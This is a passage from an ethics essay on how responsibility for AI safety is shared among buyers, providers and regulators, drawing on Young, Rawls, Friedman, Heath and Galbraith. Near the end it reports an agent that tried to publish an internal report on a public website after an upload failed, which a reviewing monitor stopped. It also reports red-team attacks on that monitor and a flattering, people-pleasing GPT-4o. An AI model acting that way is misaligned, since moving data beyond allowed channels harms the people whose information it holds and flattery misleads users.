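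Researchers have also used the idea of structural injustice to study software that helps make decisions about people. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes how a chain of causes can produce injustice without anyone being blameworthy at any particular point. For example, a court may use an algorithm's risk scores to decide whom to imprison, and high imprisonment rates may then damage a community. The paper assumes that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for such consequences. A bank that uses an AI model to assess loan applications is both a buyer and a decision-maker in this sense.

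### What a subscriber, a bank and a defence ministry should do

Young offers four guides to what each person should do. Power is their influence over the process. Privilege is how much they benefit from it, and so how easily they could bear the burden of changing. Interest is what they would gain from reform. Collective ability is how easily they can organise with others.

| Guide | Individual subscriber | Large bank | Defence ministry |
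|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Almost none alone | Can negotiate with providers | Can set terms for many suppliers |
| Privilege | Modest benefits, little spare time | Large benefits, expert staff | Large budget, sometimes looser rules |
| Interest | Could become a victim | Could lose money to AI-assisted fraud | Wants reliable models but few limits |
| Collective ability | Consumer groups and online campaigns | Industry bodies | Allied governments |

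Subscribers have light duties. They could report dangerous answers, support a consumer group that presses providers for better safeguards, and avoid giving low ratings to refusals they think were justified. The users who protested over GPT-4o showed that consumers can organise quickly, though few of them wanted stricter safeguards.

A large bank should do more. The US banks that helped Anthropic redesign its data retention rule could use the same contacts to ask for better protection of people who are neither customers nor staff. If eight banks split a $2 million independent safety test, each would pay $250,000, and they could share the results with schools that can't afford a test. Any joint demands would have to comply with competition law.

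The bank also has duties as a seller if it builds its own chatbot on a provider's model. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* argues that Young's theory is in many ways well suited to outsourcing and app-based platforms, where companies are closely connected but it is hard to find a past act to blame. The bank's relationship with its AI provider is similar. If the chatbot misleads customers, the bank should work with the provider to fix it without waiting to settle whose fault it was.

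A large defence ministry has the heaviest duties because it can change the terms on which a whole industry sells to it. It should pay for tests of how models could harm civilians and accept contract limits that protect civilians. It should also let suppliers who refuse its terms sell to everyone else. A ministry with less influence over American providers, such as Britain's, could do more by agreeing common terms with allies than by acting alone.

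However, Beck (2020) points out in *Two forms of responsibility* that the guides can conflict. Those with the most power and privilege often have the least interest in reform, such as countries that earn their money from exporting fossil fuels. A defence ministry that wants few limits on AI is similar, and Young doesn't explain how to weigh its power against its lack of interest. It would make sense to base a buyer's duty on its power, and to use its interest only to predict whether it will act willingly. Otherwise a buyer could reduce its duty by profiting more from the problem.

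### Whether inaction deserves blame

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that Young can't separate responsibility from blame for long. Suppose a bank knows it could easily press its provider for better safeguards but does nothing for ten years. If responsibility only concerns what the bank should do next, the bank can't be blamed for any of those years. Nussbaum thinks that people who keep neglecting a duty must at some point be guilty of neglecting it.

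Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, make the same objection and add that a buyer who expects no blame for waiting has a reason to wait. They also think Young's approach can divide duties unfairly. If duties depend on present capacity, a country that wasted money on its military would owe less than one that spent carefully. Similarly, a bank that dismissed its AI safety staff to save money would be less able to evaluate models, and could claim a smaller duty than a competitor that kept theirs.

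In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young accepts that we may still criticise people for doing too little or acting ineffectively. But after ten years of inaction, it is hard to see how criticising the bank would differ from blaming it.

A better reply is to blame the bank for its inaction but not for a stranger's attack. This gives up Young's strict separation of responsibility from blame but keeps her more important point, that people can have a duty to improve a situation even if they did nothing wrong to create it. Beck also rejects the separation. He argues that Young misread Hannah Arendt, the philosopher she drew on, and that Arendt's work implies people can be blameworthy for refusing political responsibility unless they are powerless.

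Young also avoided blame for the practical reason that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli respond that the anti-sweatshop campaign succeeded partly because it blamed companies such as Nike, which made shoppers feel involved. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, likewise argues that Young's approach is less realistic and less socially effective than it appears. Public blame would probably work better on a famous AI provider or a large bank than on a school that has never heard of the filter.

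Barry and Ferracioli doubt that we need a separate theory. Young assumes that people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller or absent without their act, but the law often doesn't require this. For example, if two people each light a fire large enough to burn down a house and the fires merge, both are liable.

Another test counts an act as contributing to a harm if the act was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to cause the harm. Suppose a provider will drop a filter if at least 600,000 customers prefer fewer refusals, and a million do. No single customer changes the outcome, but each belongs to many possible groups of exactly 600,000, and any such group would fall below the threshold if it lost one member. Under this test, all one million customers contributed.

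Barry and Ferracioli would ask contributors to bear some of the burden of reform if they can find out what would help and do it without great sacrifice. A large bank meets these conditions, but a school with no technical staff may not. A broader version of liability would therefore give AI buyers much the same duties as Young's theory does.

### How much each buyer must do

Young lets people decide how much they can do, and she conceded that her guides were imprecise. Erck's *Taking responsibility responsibly* examines what the goal of remedying injustice requires of individuals, and whether any action, however small, would be enough. If responsibility "aims at results", as Young put it, some actions are not enough. A bank that published a pledge about safe AI but kept buying as before would not have met its duty.

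McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* proposes a more definite duty, to take part in global civil society. An AI buyer might do this by joining an organisation that presses for safer models. This duty specifies the kind of action a subscriber should take, but still not how many hours to spend on it.

Some vagueness about a subscriber's responsibility is reasonable, because a subscriber also buys clothes, rents a home and takes part in many other processes that may be unjust. Spending an hour a year on each of fifty such problems would take more than a full working week. Young accepted that nobody can work on everything. A bank that buys AI services has less of an excuse, because it can pay someone to work on the problem.

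It is also unclear why responsibility should depend on buying. Gunnemyr (2020) argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that participating in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A retired security engineer who has never paid for an AI model might find flaws in its safeguards that a thousand subscribers would miss. Young could reply that the engineer is connected to the market in some other way, perhaps through a pension fund that owns shares in a provider. But if such loose connections are enough, almost everyone shares the responsibility, and being a buyer adds little to it. The engineer's skill seems a better reason to ask for their help than their connection through a pension fund.

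## Whether buyers may leave safety to regulators

A head teacher could accept that schools share some responsibility for an unsafe AI market and still think that fixing it is the government's job. Legislators can set one standard for every provider. Regulators can hire people who understand filters, and they can fine companies that break the rules. Since she already votes, pays taxes and obeys the law, perhaps she may buy whichever model helps her teachers most.

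Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a division of moral labour. Institutions look after the overall result, and people pursue their own aims within the rules.

### Rules for institutions, freedom for people

The best-known version comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls applied his principles of justice to what he called the basic structure, a society's main political and social institutions, such as its constitution and its legal and economic systems. Other principles apply to individuals, and Halliday's *Justice, Institutions, and Luck* (2013) quotes Rawls's warning that the two kinds "must be discussed separately". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that if the institutions are fair, people may use their liberties as they see fit within the rules.

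Rawls had a practical reason for this. Many separate transactions, each fair, can add up to an unfair result that nobody intended. A tax system can correct that result year after year, but a person buying a shirt can't. A school is in much the same position as the shirt buyer when its subscription is one of a million that together lead a provider to drop a filter.

Thomas Nagel's *Equality and Partiality* (1991) starts from a conflict within each person between recognizing that everyone's life matters equally and caring more about one's own family and projects. Good institutions would meet many of the impartial demands and leave people room for their own lives. A nurse whose taxes pay for a regulator, for example, wouldn't have to spend her evenings reading safety reports. But Nagel thought it was hard for people to support equality as citizens while taking as much as they could get as earners.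 An AI buyer might similarly vote for strict safety rules and then shop for the least restricted model.

In a 2005 symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler describes the division of moral labour as a strategy for accommodating diverse values and denies that it is "an apology for economic self-interest". On that reading, it helps the head teacher, who has pupils to look after, more than the phone company that demanded a filter be removed to reduce complaints.

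Even Rawls thought individuals have a duty not to injure others, whatever their institutions are like. He thought they must also support just institutions and help create them where they are missing, as long as the burden on them isn't too great. So in his theory, a buyer who discovers that no rule covers a danger has some reason to press for one.

### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman defended a similar division of responsibility for companies in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argues that executives work for a company's owners and should usually make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or employees. He compares this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he thinks only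 a government should do.

He also doubts that executives would know what to do. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation may simply cause shortages, and cannot work out the company's fair share of the effort. Customers may also leave for less scrupulous competitors.

A bank's purchasing manager could use Friedman's argument to explain why she won't pay extra for a safeguard that protects strangers, since she would be spending her shareholders' money. A subscriber who pays for her own account can't use it, because Friedman has no objection to people spending their own money on good causes, and he points out that customers could do so separately if they wished. She is therefore free to buy the safer model, and his argument gives her no reason to think she doesn't need to.

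If everyone followed Friedman, the provider's managers would add only safeguards that were profitable or required by law, and the bank's managers would buy on the same basis. Strangers would then depend on the law and on whatever safeguards individual subscribers chose to pay for.

Joseph Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) also defends the pursuit of profit, but for a reason that limits it. Under ideal conditions, competition leads to Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Those conditions require that nobody can push costs onto outsiders. A company that profits from this kind of market failure undermines the benefits that justified letting it seek profit.

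Heath compares business to sport. A football player about to kick a field goal needn't worry about how the other team will feel, but he shouldn't cheat or exploit gaps in the rules. For companies, Heath's rules of sportsmanship include minimising harm to outsiders, helping customers understand what they are buying, and not opposing regulation that corrects market failures. These duties matter most where regulation falls short. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, quote his view that the law is "a somewhat blunt instrument".

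Heath's book is mainly about managers, but Endörfer and Larue argue that its duties must apply to everyone in a market, because the market wouldn't become efficient if customers exploited the failures that managers avoided. According to Mejia and Mass, Heath's later book *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023) extends the approach to all economic actors.

Heath wants companies to behave as though the market were perfectly competitive. A buyer can apply the same standard to the earlier example of a safeguard that leaves its user $6 a month worse off but saves other people $20. In a market without failures, a buyer who chose the model without the safeguard would have to pay for that $20 of harm. Even after gaining $6, they would be $14 worse off, so they would choose the safeguard. By Heath's standard, a buyer who picks the model without it to save $6 is exploiting a market failure, even if the purchase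 is legal.

### The argument in steps

The head teacher's defence depends on five premises:

1. When institutions protect outsiders adequately, people may pursue their own aims within the rules.
2. Rules on AI safety exist.
3. The rules cover the harm that the purchase could contribute to.
4. Someone enforces them.
5. The buyer does nothing to weaken them.

If all five are true, she may choose the model she likes best.

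The rules don't have to be perfect for buyers to rely on them. Suppose an AI model would do $20 of harm to strangers if there were no law, and the law prevents $17 of it. If a stricter model would prevent the other $3 but leave the buyer $6 worse off, the buyer can reasonably decline it. If the law prevented only $5 of the harm, the stricter model would save strangers $15 for the same $6, and the buyer could no longer claim that the law had dealt with the problem.

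The fifth premise is about the buyer's behaviour, so it can be true for a school and false for a bank that buys the same model.

### Critics of the division

Dualism is the view that institutions and personal conduct need different fundamental principles (Farrelly 2005, *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*). Monists reject this division, at least as a basic moral principle.

Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, argues that the same fundamental principles apply to institutions and individuals. He agrees that institutions reduce the burden on individuals, but he considers this a practical advantage. By that reasoning, it is usually sensible for buyers to rely on a regulator, but if the regulator doesn't act, buyers still have to address the safety problem themselves.

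Dualists and monists would give most buyers the same advice if the regulator did its job, but they can disagree when it doesn't. Suppose a bank could spend $250,000 either on campaigning for a better law or on safety tests that would prevent five attacks a year. Rawls's duty to support just institutions favours the campaign. Murphy would want to know which option does more good. If the campaign had a 10% chance of producing a law that prevented 100 attacks a year, it would prevent ten a year on average, and he could recommend it too. If the chance were only 2%, it would prevent two on average, and the tests would do more good.

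Rawls allows some people to earn more than others if the extra pay leads them to do work that benefits the worst off. G. A. Cohen replied that talented people often need the extra pay only because they won't do the work for less, and that they wouldn't hold out for it if they really accepted Rawls's principles.

Cohen compared them to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that these parents won't get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could honestly give the same advice, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the one making the second claim true.

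Some AI buyers are in a milder version of this position. A business might tell legislators to keep safety rules light because customers will otherwise switch to unregulated models. If the business itself plans to switch, it is describing its own choice, not making a forecast as an economist would be, and legislators can fairly ask it to justify that choice.

Much of this debate is about equality of income. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *Equality and Division*, reports that Scheffler's account of the division suggests a way to deflect the egalitarian criticism of Rawls, but she questions whether equality is valuable in itself. Buyers can't avoid the problem of AI safety by questioning the value of equality, because someone who doesn't care about equality can still object to a purchase that helps a violent man find his victim.

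### Cost, ignorance and fairness

Defenders of leaving safety to regulators can also reply that individuals lack the means or knowledge to do what institutions should do, or would end up doing other people's share.

The argument from cost is stronger for sellers than for most buyers. According to Endörfer and Larue, Heath concedes that competition would quickly eliminate a company that followed all his rules while its rivals ignored them. He thinks this can excuse a company that breaks the rules but doesn't make its conduct right. A subscriber who chooses the safer model in the example loses only $6 a month. A small translation agency has a better excuse if it would lose its clients by refusing to use the faster, less restricted model its rivals use.

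A more serious problem is that buyers may not know how much safety to ask for. Endörfer and Larue describe a factory that pollutes a river on which its customers live. The best amount of pollution may not be zero, because some pollution keeps the product cheap, and the factory has no reliable way to find out how much its customers would accept. A school likewise can't tell how strict an AI filter should be, and the strictest setting isn't necessarily the best. This is a good reason to leave such decisions to specialists, although Heath admits that governments often lack the information too.

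The phone company can't rely on this reply, because even without knowing the ideal setting, it could have realised that removing a filter on home addresses for everyone would help stalkers. Endörfer and Larue suggest a less demanding duty than Heath's. Their duty includes not exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. It would require little of the school but would rule out the phone company's demand, unless the company could show that the harm was unlikely or small.

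As for fairness, Murphy notes that people usually judge whether a moral demand is reasonable by how much it burdens those who comply. His own work on beneficence proposes a different limit, that nobody has to do more because others do less. Suppose 1,000 businesses could prevent a harm by contributing $1,000 each to safety testing, but half refuse. The other 500 would need to pay $2,000 each to prevent it. Under Murphy's limit they still owe only $1,000 each, so some of the harm will continue, but the others' refusal doesn't excuse them from paying that amount.

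### What the law covers at the end of 2026

The second premise, that rules exist, is true in some places. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

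California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. An Illinois law puts a duty on buyers, and since January 2026 has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants. The White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary, so a school can't rely on a regulator to enforce it.

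The third premise is much less secure. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 20 extra attacks a year in the phone company example would be separate incidents with one victim each, far below California's threshold. The attackers would be breaking criminal law, but it doesn't require the provider to keep its filter. The European definition of serious risk is broader and includes large-scale threats to public safety and fundamental rights. The Commission might object if the provider removed an important filter, but a buyer can't assume that it would.

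The California law also lets each developer write its own safety plan. The state can penalise a company for breaking its promises, but the law mostly doesn't set how strict those promises must be. If customers prefer models with fewer restrictions, a provider can write a less demanding plan, publish its reasons and follow the new plan. A buyer who relies on California's regulators to set the standard is therefore leaving much of it to the provider, which may be influenced by what buyers want.

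Penalties affect the fourth premise. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. A company earning $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, takes in that much in about eight minutes. The largest European fine for the same company would be about $2 billion, so a one-in-ten chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $200 million. In the earlier example, where each week of delay cost a provider $65 million, avoiding that risk would justify waiting about three weeks. The European rules could therefore change a release decision if companies believe the Commission will use its powers, which are only four months old in December 2026.

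The head teacher's defence is strongest for catastrophic risks in Europe, where she can point to a regulator with real powers and much more expertise than a school has. It is weaker for everyday harms to individuals, which are also the harms a school or a bank can most easily understand.

### When the buyer also writes the rules

A defence ministry can't rely on regulation the way a school can. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security can waive its own prohibitions on AI. A department that justifies a purchase by citing its own policy is relying on a decision it made and can change.

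Friedman complained that a socially responsible executive would be "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist". A department comes close to that description when it writes the policy, buys the model and has its own lawyers decide in secret whether a use complies. It has a democratic mandate, which Friedman's executive lacks. But Friedman valued the separation of powers as well as elections, and a classified programme may have little separation.

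Whether a government buyer may leave safety to regulators depends on which part of government it is. A state school has no more say over AI law than a private one. A Pentagon official can also fairly rely on limits that Congress sets, because Congress can investigate the department and cut its budget. If Congress passes the Senate committee's proposal that operators must be able to stop autonomous weapons, the Pentagon will have an outside rule to follow. Until then, it should do a regulator's work itself, for example by having people who don't report to the programme's managers test the models and by keeping records that Congress can inspect.

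Governments may have good reasons to exempt their armed forces from civilian rules, since an enemy could use a public safety report to learn how a weapon works. The exemption removes a legal duty, but it doesn't reduce the danger to people whom a faulty weapon might hit.

A government's own purchases can also give other buyers less reason to leave safety to its regulators. The official who should suspend an unsafe model may work for an administration whose army depends on it. Trusting that official is even harder to justify if the government has just spent months demanding that providers remove their restrictions.

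### Businesses that oppose the rules

Suppose a bank buys the least restricted model available and says that safety is a matter for legislators. The same year, it pays lobbyists to defeat a bill that would have required a safeguard the model lacks. This lobbying makes the fifth premise false and helps make the second and third false too.

Heath would condemn this, because his rules forbid companies to oppose regulation that corrects market failures. Friedman's essay is less clear. He tells companies to stay within the rules of the game, but doesn't discuss whether they may pay to change them. But he criticises reformers who fail to persuade a majority and then try to get their way by undemocratic means. A bank that used money and private access to block a safety law that a majority supported would be open to similar criticism.

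*Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that Heath misclassifies rent-seeking, in which companies use political influence to gain income without producing anything of value. According to the paper, when rent-seeking leads to bad results, it is a failure of government, not of the market. If that is right, a buyer can't assume that the state will correct market failures, since companies may have influenced the state's decision.

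Lobbying against a safety bill is sometimes justified. A bill meant to stop fraud might make AI providers block so many harmless requests that a bank's own fraud team couldn't work, and legislators need to know that. Heath's duty covers rules that aim to correct a market failure, but a badly written rule with that aim can still do more harm than good. A bank that opposes the bill but proposes a workable alternative can honestly say that it wants the law to deal with the problem. If it opposes every version, including those that would cost it almost nothing, it is trying to prevent the regulation that it relies on to deal with the problem.

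Large businesses often leave lobbying to a trade association, so the managers who choose an AI model may not know what the association is telling legislators on their behalf. They can call and ask. If the association is trying to defeat the rule that a business cites as its reason for not worrying about safety, the business can ask the association to stop, or publicly disagree with it.

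## When providers say that customers wanted it

A pharmacist who sold a strong painkiller without a prescription might say that the customer wanted it. That explains the sale but doesn't defend it. If she adds that the customer had a gun, she has an excuse, because she had no real choice. If she says instead that he was in agony and no doctor could see him until morning, she is offering a justification, because she is claiming the sale was right.

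AI providers also cite their customers when they loosen a safeguard. To explain the decision this way, a provider needs evidence that demand affected the decision. To excuse it, the provider needs evidence that it couldn't reasonably have refused, and to justify it, the provider needs evidence that the customers were right.

### What the companies have said

Several providers' statements cite customer demand mainly to explain a decision. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after "clear feedback from a subset" of its paying users. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a program would approve most of Claude Code's actions by default, and said the design balanced "users' desire not to be interrupted" against the need to prevent harm.

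Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced models it had built from government customers' feedback. They "refuse less" when handling classified material. An intelligence analyst can't do much with a model that won't read secret documents. Anthropic said the models had passed its usual safety tests.

A company can give an explanation without defending what it did, as OpenAI did when it called the flattering GPT-4o update a mistake.

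On 16 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company wanted to "treat our adult users like adults". For example, he wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't give suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. In October he announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*, he said that restrictions OpenAI had adopted out of concern for users with mental health problems had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many others. He was justifying fewer restrictions by claiming that those other users should get what they wanted.

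Google's statement about its Pentagon agreement is also closer to a justification. The deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company as saying on 28 April 2026 that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. Mentioning the other suppliers hints that Google was only doing what they did, but it probably wouldn't have said it was proud of a deal it had to make.

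None of these companies said it had no choice, perhaps because that excuse implies that the change was bad. Anthropic's policy on competitors comes closest to saying this, since it would let the company continue development when a rival is close behind.

OpenAI would have trouble defending its own Pentagon deal by saying that the customer wanted it. Jeremy Lewin, a US official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Anthropic's refusal was risky and expensive, but it shows that a provider could refuse.

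### The case for giving customers what they want

Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the idea that customers' choices should determine what companies make. One argument for it is that customers know things that companies don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose essays appear in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. An AI provider's safety team similarly can't tell whether someone asking for a love scene is lonely or writing a novel.

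Even if the team did know better, adults may be entitled to make choices that are bad for them. Altman compared ChatGPT to the cinema, where adults can watch films that children can't.

Paternalism, or restricting people for their own good, also takes away things people value. Suppose a limit on romantic conversation saves 1,000 users from an unhealthy attachment but deprives a million others of something worth $2 a month to each of them. Those users lose $2 million in value a month, or $2,000 for each person protected. That may be worthwhile if the harm is severe, but a provider should at least try to work out whether it is.

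A provider that applies different rules to different people must also be able to tell them apart. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's age-prediction software had mistaken some adults for teenagers. Altman acknowledged that asking for identification instead would compromise adults' privacy.

These arguments are strongest when customers risk only their own welfare. Altman's principle has the same limit, since he would allow only as much freedom as is possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". By that standard, a customer's wishes can't by themselves justify putting a stranger in danger.

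### Galbraith, Hayek and invented wants

Consumer sovereignty is less convincing if companies create the wishes they claim to serve. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. We would be right to help him get these things. But if he had raised the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up again, getting rid of some demons might help him more than buying more shirts.

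Galbraith thought people in modern economies want many things because their neighbours have them or because companies spend heavily on advertising them. He took the need for advertising as a sign that many wants aren't urgent, since nobody has to persuade a hungry man to want food. He concluded that we can't assume people are better off just because the economy produces more for them.

In a 1961 reply, Hayek agreed that society creates most of our wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought that probably only the desires for food, shelter and sex are innate. He argued that literature isn't worthless just because nobody wanted novels before they existed and schools teach children to like poetry.

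Hayek also argued that no single producer can determine what people want, because competitors and other consumers also influence those wants. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could.

His first argument works well for AI. Hardly any programmers wanted a coding agent fifteen years ago, yet coding agents now save them real work. His second argument is weaker, because a chatbot can influence people in ways that a 1961 advertisement couldn't. It talks to each user separately, it may remember what they said last month, and its developer can train the next version on their reactions. But the launch of GPT-5 supports Hayek, because OpenAI wanted its customers to prefer the new model and thousands of them demanded the old one.

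We can judge a provider without settling this debate. A customer's want can be important even if the provider helped create it, but the provider can't then treat it as pressure that came entirely from outside.

### Where demand for looser AI came from

Marketing probably increased the demand for an adult version of ChatGPT, although users of other chatbots had wanted erotic conversations for years. Altman aimed to release it in December 2025, and another executive later expected it in early 2026. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed it to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *ChatGPT için geliştirilen yetişkin modu rafa kaldırıldı* gives other reasons, including unresolved ethical problems and objections from inside the company. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar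 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date in September.

OpenAI cited its users' wishes both when it promised the feature and when it delayed the release. A company with hundreds of millions of users can find some who want almost anything, so a claim about demand needs numbers to support it.

Default settings can also create demand. GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT, so many people who grew attached to it had never chosen it. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as "purposefully conservative". Part of the demand for fewer interruptions was therefore a reaction to Anthropic's design. Now that automatic approval is the default, growing use of it will be weak evidence of what programmers want, because many people never change their settings.

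Finally, a provider can design a model in a way that keeps people coming back. GPT-4o had a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, and OpenAI had used customers' ratings to train one version of it. In PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025), Altman says a later, friendlier ChatGPT would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". OpenAI may never have intended to make anyone dependent, but a company that keeps choosing the version people rate most highly can end up with one that some of them find very hard to give up.

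### Four tests for a claim about demand

Someone who hears that customers wanted a change can ask four questions:

1. Did the provider measure the demand, or assume it?
2. Did the provider help to create it?
3. Could a safer product have met it?
4. Did the people who bear the risk have a say?

If the provider only assumed that the demand existed, even its explanation is doubtful. If it created the demand or could have met it more safely, the demand is a poor excuse. The fourth question matters most when the provider uses demand as a justification, because customers can't consent on behalf of other people.

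**Restored companion-like models.** OpenAI didn't say how many subscribers had asked for GPT-4o in August 2025. In January 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, which may be too low for a service with several hundred million weekly users.

OpenAI had helped create the demand by making a warm, agreeable model the default. A safer model could have met some of that demand, since someone who wanted a pleasant writing partner might be satisfied with the adjustable warmth of later models. But Fortune reports that some GPT-4o users disliked GPT-5.2 partly because its guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. A safer model probably could not have satisfied these users, because the risk came from the relationship they wanted.

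Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, notes that OpenAI's version for teenagers, launched in August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He argues that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults. The teenage version shows that OpenAI could build a more cautious model, but it doesn't show that adults would accept it.

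The subscribers who chose GPT-4o had a say, but that means little for someone who is losing touch with reality, and their families had no say at all. OpenAI's justification is therefore good for the novelist but weak for the users the company was most worried about.

Anthropic measured the demand for automatic approval of agents' actions much more carefully. By its count, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. This is strong evidence that people disliked the prompts. It doesn't show that they wanted a program to decide for them, since they might have been just as happy with prompts only for risky commands.

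Automatic approval was already safer than no checks at all, and Anthropic could improve the reviewing program without bringing back the prompts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the program and recommended changes, which Anthropic made. In a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised program caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it used to catch. Customers' impatience therefore wouldn't excuse a careless replacement, even if it can explain why Anthropic replaced the prompts.

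Programmers can switch off automatic approval, but the people whose information an agent handles can't. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the reviewing program stopped it. If a customer's agent did the same with a report about patients, the patients would be relying on a safeguard they had never heard of.

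The Pentagon put its demand for lawful-use clauses in writing, but one customer's demand doesn't show what a provider's other customers want. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% after OpenAI announced its deal. The Decoder reported that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store and that OpenAI responded by publishing details of the contract and taking questions.

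The Pentagon wrote the demand itself, but OpenAI's reason for selling to it resembles an example from Galbraith. OpenAI said that its technology would introduce new risks and that it wanted America's defenders to have the best tools. Galbraith describes a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full. The comparison is a little unfair, because the risks from other companies' models would give the military a real need even if OpenAI closed. But by its own account, OpenAI contributes to that need.

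A safer contract could have met most of the demand, since the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two bans for two years.

The people whom an agency might watch or attack had no part in the negotiations. Even Google's staff had little influence. More than 560 of them published a letter urging the company to refuse a classified deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google signed one at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg Government (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Lawful-use clauses do worst on the fourth test, so the Pentagon's wishes are a better explanation for the clauses than a justification.

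### Why blaming the buyer doesn't clear the provider

A provider might hope that it is less to blame for a change if its customers are also to blame. This assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide between them.

In the earlier example, a phone company got a provider to remove its filter on home addresses. Suppose the contract was worth $50 million. Suppose instead that no customer had asked, and the provider removed the filter because of a faulty forecast that doing so would bring in $50 million in sales. In both cases, the provider knew what the filter was for, could have kept it, and removed it for the same amount of money, so it is equally responsible. The phone company is also responsible in the first case, but that doesn't reduce the provider's responsibility.

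The mistake is easy to make because compensation can be split like a bill. If a court awards the victim $1 million and the phone company pays $400,000, the provider owes only $600,000. But the phone company's payment doesn't change what the provider knew or did.

A buyer's pressure can make a provider less responsible by leaving it less choice. If the US government had carried out its threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, Anthropic would have been less responsible for the results because it couldn't have refused. A provider may also be less responsible if a customer lied about how it planned to use the model, or if the provider contributed little. These reasons depend on the provider's situation, not on how much blame the buyer deserves.

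The same is true for buyers. If a provider's advertising persuades a business that an agent is safe to run unsupervised, the business is less responsible for an accident it had no reason to expect. But if the business switched off the checks after its engineers warned that the agent could reach customers' medical records, the advertising is a poor excuse.
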